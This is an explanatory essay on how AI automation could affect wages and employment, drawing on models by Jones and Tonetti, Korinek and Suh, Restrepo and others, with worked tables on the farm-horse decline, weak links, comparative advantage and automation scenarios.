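Spending can always move to other industries, but jobs move with it only if those industries need people. Workers who left farms and factories went into services, and AI is advancing fastest in office services. Workers would next have to move to the services that AI improves least, such as nursing or childcare.

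The argument that new kinds of work will keep people employed has a similar weakness. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat new jobs as new combinations of old basic tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what result one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. An AI that can do every basic task can therefore do any new job that combines them.

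### The horses

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, much as farm horses lost theirs to the tractor. The table gives rounded census and Department of Agriculture counts.

| Year | Horses and mules on American farms |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4 million |
| 1900 | 21 million |
| 1915 | 26 million |
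| 1930 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 14 million |
| 1950 | 8 million |
| 1960 | 3 million |

For 75 years, demand for horses grew as technology improved. Railways carried far more goods than wagons had, and horses hauled the goods to and from the stations. Reapers and bigger ploughs needed larger teams of horses. Someone reasoning from this record in 1915 would have expected the next improvement in transport to create more work for horses.

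The petrol engine made transport cheaper, and Americans bought much more of it, just as they had bought more cloth. But cars, lorries and tractors did the extra hauling. Pulling and carrying were almost the only work horses did, and engines could do both, so horses had no other industry to move to. They were also expensive to keep, since about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland grew their feed. Once a horse's work was worth less than the cost of keeping it, farmers stopped breeding replacements.

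Unlike horses, people do thousands of kinds of work and can learn more, so a machine would need a far wider range of abilities to replace them. People are also customers, and some of them prefer to be served by other people. They can own machines and vote for taxes on them, so they can have an income without working. The number of horses adjusted to the demand for their work, but people whose work loses its value still need to live. The horse record is good evidence that growing demand for a service does not protect its former providers once a machine can do every part of the work more cheaply, but it is not evidence that AI will be such a machine.

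### If some tasks still need people

Suppose a restaurant has 100 workers, and its meals need equal amounts of cooking and serving. The two tasks are perfect complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for less of the other. If a machine does all the cooking at no cost, all 100 workers can serve, and the restaurant produces twice as many meals. If labour is the only scarce input and restaurants compete for workers, pay doubles too. Automating 90 per cent of the work would raise output and pay tenfold, and automating 99 per cent would raise them a hundredfold.

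The general formula, which follows from the model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), is

output gain = (1 / (1 − β))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do free of charge, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that still hold back production "weak links".

Computing offers evidence that weak links hold back output. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". The share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. We would expect this if computing power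 has become abundant and other things limit output.

The restaurant example assumes that cooks can become waiters at once. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if AI does all office work, worth a third of GDP, perfectly and for free, while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. The table extends their example by assuming that half the workforce does office work, half does other work, and the remaining third of income goes to equipment.

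| Stage | Output | Total pay | Pay per person in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| AI does all office work; office workers are idle | 119 | 59 | 178 |
| Office workers move into the other jobs | 148 | 25 | 37 |
| Firms double their other equipment | 238 | 119 | 178 |

In the second row, the people in the remaining jobs do very well because their work is scarce. When office workers join them, labour stops being scarce, and a shortage of equipment limits output instead. Pay recovers only after firms have invested in more equipment. The numbers are extreme because the example leaves out gradual adjustment, but the middle stage has happened on a small scale. Autor cites a study of American estate agents which found that, when house prices rose, so many people entered the trade that average earnings did not rise.

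In three futures simulated by Jones and Tonetti, the long-run outcome depends on whether the last few tasks still need people. If about 3 per cent of tasks always do, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100 per cent, because everything else becomes abundant. If machines can do every task, capital's share reaches 100 per cent and growth explodes. In a case between the two, the shares stay roughly as they are. If AI continues the historical pace of automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and the explosion comes before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

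These dates are sensitive to the estimate of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti made by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT's answers implied. The finding that very different futures can look alike for decades is more robust, and it means steady wages in the 2020s are poor evidence about the 2050s.

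Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Economists regard these as a serious constraint, but people who expect AI to take over the remaining links as well have little reason to agree. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) agrees that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of the links, but expects this to take a long time.

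### If machines can do everything

Some economists reply that people would have work even if machines were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of machine time produces 100 reports or 10 haircuts, and an hour of a person's time produces one of either. Each haircut by a machine means ten fewer reports, whereas each haircut by a person means only one fewer. If machine time is scarce, it is therefore more efficient to use the machines for reports and leave the haircuts to people.

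But the argument also implies a ceiling on the wage. An hour of a person's haircutting saves a tenth of a machine-hour, so nobody will pay more for it than a tenth of the machine's hourly rent. If a machine-hour rents for $500, the person can earn up to $50 an hour, but at a rent of $5 the ceiling is 50 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees some work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Cheap machines would also lower the price of many goods, but perhaps not of food and housing, which need land and energy that data centres and robots also use.

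Restrepo (2025), who advises the AI company Anthropic on economics, works out the general case in *We Won't be Missed*. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth cannot continue, from supplementary work, which the economy can leave at a fixed level. Producing food and energy, running logistics and doing science are probably bottlenecks, whereas hospitality, the arts and academic economics may be supplementary.

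In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did an essential task, output could grow only as fast as people did more of that task. Computing power would keep growing, so it would eventually become worthwhile to use some of it for the task. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because the machine economy becomes like a very large country trading with a very small one. The large country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

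A worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. That value stops growing while output continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54, so even billions of brains would supply a negligible fraction of total computing power.

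Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so competitive employers must pay them at least as much as they could earn there. This holds only if workers need nothing that AI also uses. If they need land, energy or machines, they have to outbid the AI economy for them. His starting point is also an economy with no computing power, so his argument does not rule out wages falling below today's level, which depends on a great deal of equipment.

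### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model the path towards full automation. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and automation moves up the ranking as computing improves. The remaining tasks complement the automated ones, so automation at first makes people's work more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks.

The table applies their formula to an economy whose machines have ten times the capacity of its workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output and the wage both start at 1.

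| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises almost fivefold and then falls back to its starting point, and most of the fall comes before machines can do everything. More investment postpones the fall. With ten times as many machines, the wage when machines can do 90 per cent of the work would be about 30 instead of 1.2. At 100 per cent it would still be 1, however many machines there were, because a worker's labour would be worth no more than that of the machine that could replace them.

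Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, starting from an economy in which labour receives 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and never all of them | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
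| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail needs people | Collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

The model's starting values imply that full automation would leave the wage about 64 per cent below its initial level, while output grew by 18 per cent a year. If some tasks always remain for humans, wages in the model grow fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year, because investment can keep up with automation at that pace. Above 18 per cent a year it cannot, and wages collapse. These thresholds depend on the assumed productivity of machines and are not forecasts.

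Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that supply eventually limits investment, and wages fall even if some tasks always need people. If AI speeds up research, both workers and machines become more productive, and wages can rise again after collapsing. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so their model does not show which would be larger.

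Other economists expect automation to raise wages in the long run. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. A 2019 post on the economics blog Digitopoly called this *An old result on automation and wages*.

Suppose a product sells for $1 and takes 65 cents of labour and 35 cents of equipment to make. A new method needs 40 cents of labour and 50 cents of equipment at the old wage, so it costs 90 cents. Firms that adopt it make a profit, expand and compete for workers until the profit disappears. If firms can get more equipment at an unchanged cost, the whole gain goes to wages, which rise by 25 per cent and bring the labour cost to 50 cents. Workers are better off, although their share of the revenue has fallen from 65 to 50 per cent.

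This is a sound reply to the claim that automation must impoverish workers, but it assumes that equipment is available in any quantity at a steady cost. That assumption fails during a rapid transition, when everyone wants chips at once. It also fails if land or energy becomes scarce, or if machines can do everything, including making more machines, because owners of machines can then earn permanently higher returns. And the average wage can rise while many workers lose. Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that automation could be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms the people it replaces.

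If wages did collapse, who gained would depend on who owned the machines. Autor points out that in simple economic models automation cannot impoverish workers as a group, because the workers also own the machines, but most people own little capital. He cites models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which a sudden rise in robot productivity enriches the generation that owns the robots. Later generations earn less when young and cannot afford to invest in their own skills. In those models, a suitable tax on capital would leave every generation better off.

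### Reasons work might last

Customers may want some services from people even when a machine could provide them. Even a weak preference could support wages. Suppose the economy produces 100 units of output, of which labour earns 60, and AI raises output tenfold. If customers then spend 6 per cent of their income on services they want only from people, total pay is still 60. At 10 per cent it is 100, so workers would be richer than today even though labour's share of income had fallen from 60 to 10 per cent.

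Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs". They suggest these jobs might not last if AI judges became so much fairer than human ones that leaving cases to people seemed wrong, or if robots became hard to tell from people. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were better, were always available and knew them perfectly. Spending on live music and sport suggests that some demand for human performers would survive, but these fields employ few people now, and nobody knows how far the preference for people extends.

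Computing power may also stay scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, that capacity could have done the work of 10,000 to 1 million people. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 12 to 19 doublings.

Many tasks need far less computing, however. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and a brain the equivalent of billions. Scarce computing power therefore protects human work in the tasks that are hardest for computers, which are often the ones people find easy, such as seeing, walking and handling objects. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If physical work needs enough computing, people could keep doing some of it for a long time, and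 for ever if the world's computing power stopped growing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's claim that nobody would miss human workers. It argues that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth depends on people's ability to check it, so people move into setting goals, verifying results and accepting legal responsibility. This is plausible for medicine or management, where errors may take years to appear. It is weaker for much computer code and formal mathematics, which programs can check, and it assumes that AI will not learn to check the rest.

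Laws and organisations also change slowly. Governments can require a human driver, doctor or judge, and firms take years to reorganise. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing exponentially by holding back automation. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced. Pressure to repeal such a rule would therefore grow, especially if other countries didn't have one.

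Some well-paid jobs could survive even as work became scarce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) presents a model in which a person keeps a job as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. Near full automation, the number of such jobs shrinks and total labour income can fall, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay could therefore mislead, and the share of people in work and labour's share of income would be better indicators.

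### What economists and forecasters disagree about

Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, disagreed about AI and work in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2026. Their published work has three different starting points, and Korinek's is what AI may become. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), he argues that labour earned about 20 times what people need to subsist because it was the bottleneck of the industrial age, and that it need not remain the bottleneck. He would give workers "a small sliver" of the extra output.

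Drawing on how people and machines have worked together, Autor argued in 2015 that automation raises the value of the tasks it cannot do. He thought machines were still far from matching people's judgement, flexibility and common sense. AI has since learned to do a good deal of the work that requires these abilities, which weakens his examples more than his reasoning. It is unclear how many tasks will remain for automation to complement.

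Gimbel's Budget Lab has found little sign in employment data so far that AI has disrupted the mix of jobs. However, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cautions that findings from current data are necessarily weak signals about the future. The three positions conflict less than they appear to, because Gimbel's evidence concerns the present, while Korinek's argument concerns a stage that AI has not reached. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out its own set of three expert views and concludes that governments should start preparing without waiting to learn which is right.

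The disagreement about speed is harder to reconcile. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

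On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

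The dispute is partly about whether AI that does well at AI research will also do well at other work. Much AI research consists of coding and running experiments with measurable results, so rapid progress there is weaker evidence about management, care or construction. But AI that speeds up its own development could become capable of this other work sooner than past adoption rates suggest.

Whether the change takes a few years or a few decades matters a great deal to workers, even if the end point is the same. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the workforce retires in three years and about 75 per cent in thirty. Over three decades, most people now in exposed jobs could finish their careers in them, and firms would have time to build the equipment that keeps the remaining work valuable. Over three years, nearly all of the adjustment would fall on people in mid-career,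 as it did on the older telephone operators, and younger workers might have no equivalent of the typing pool to join.
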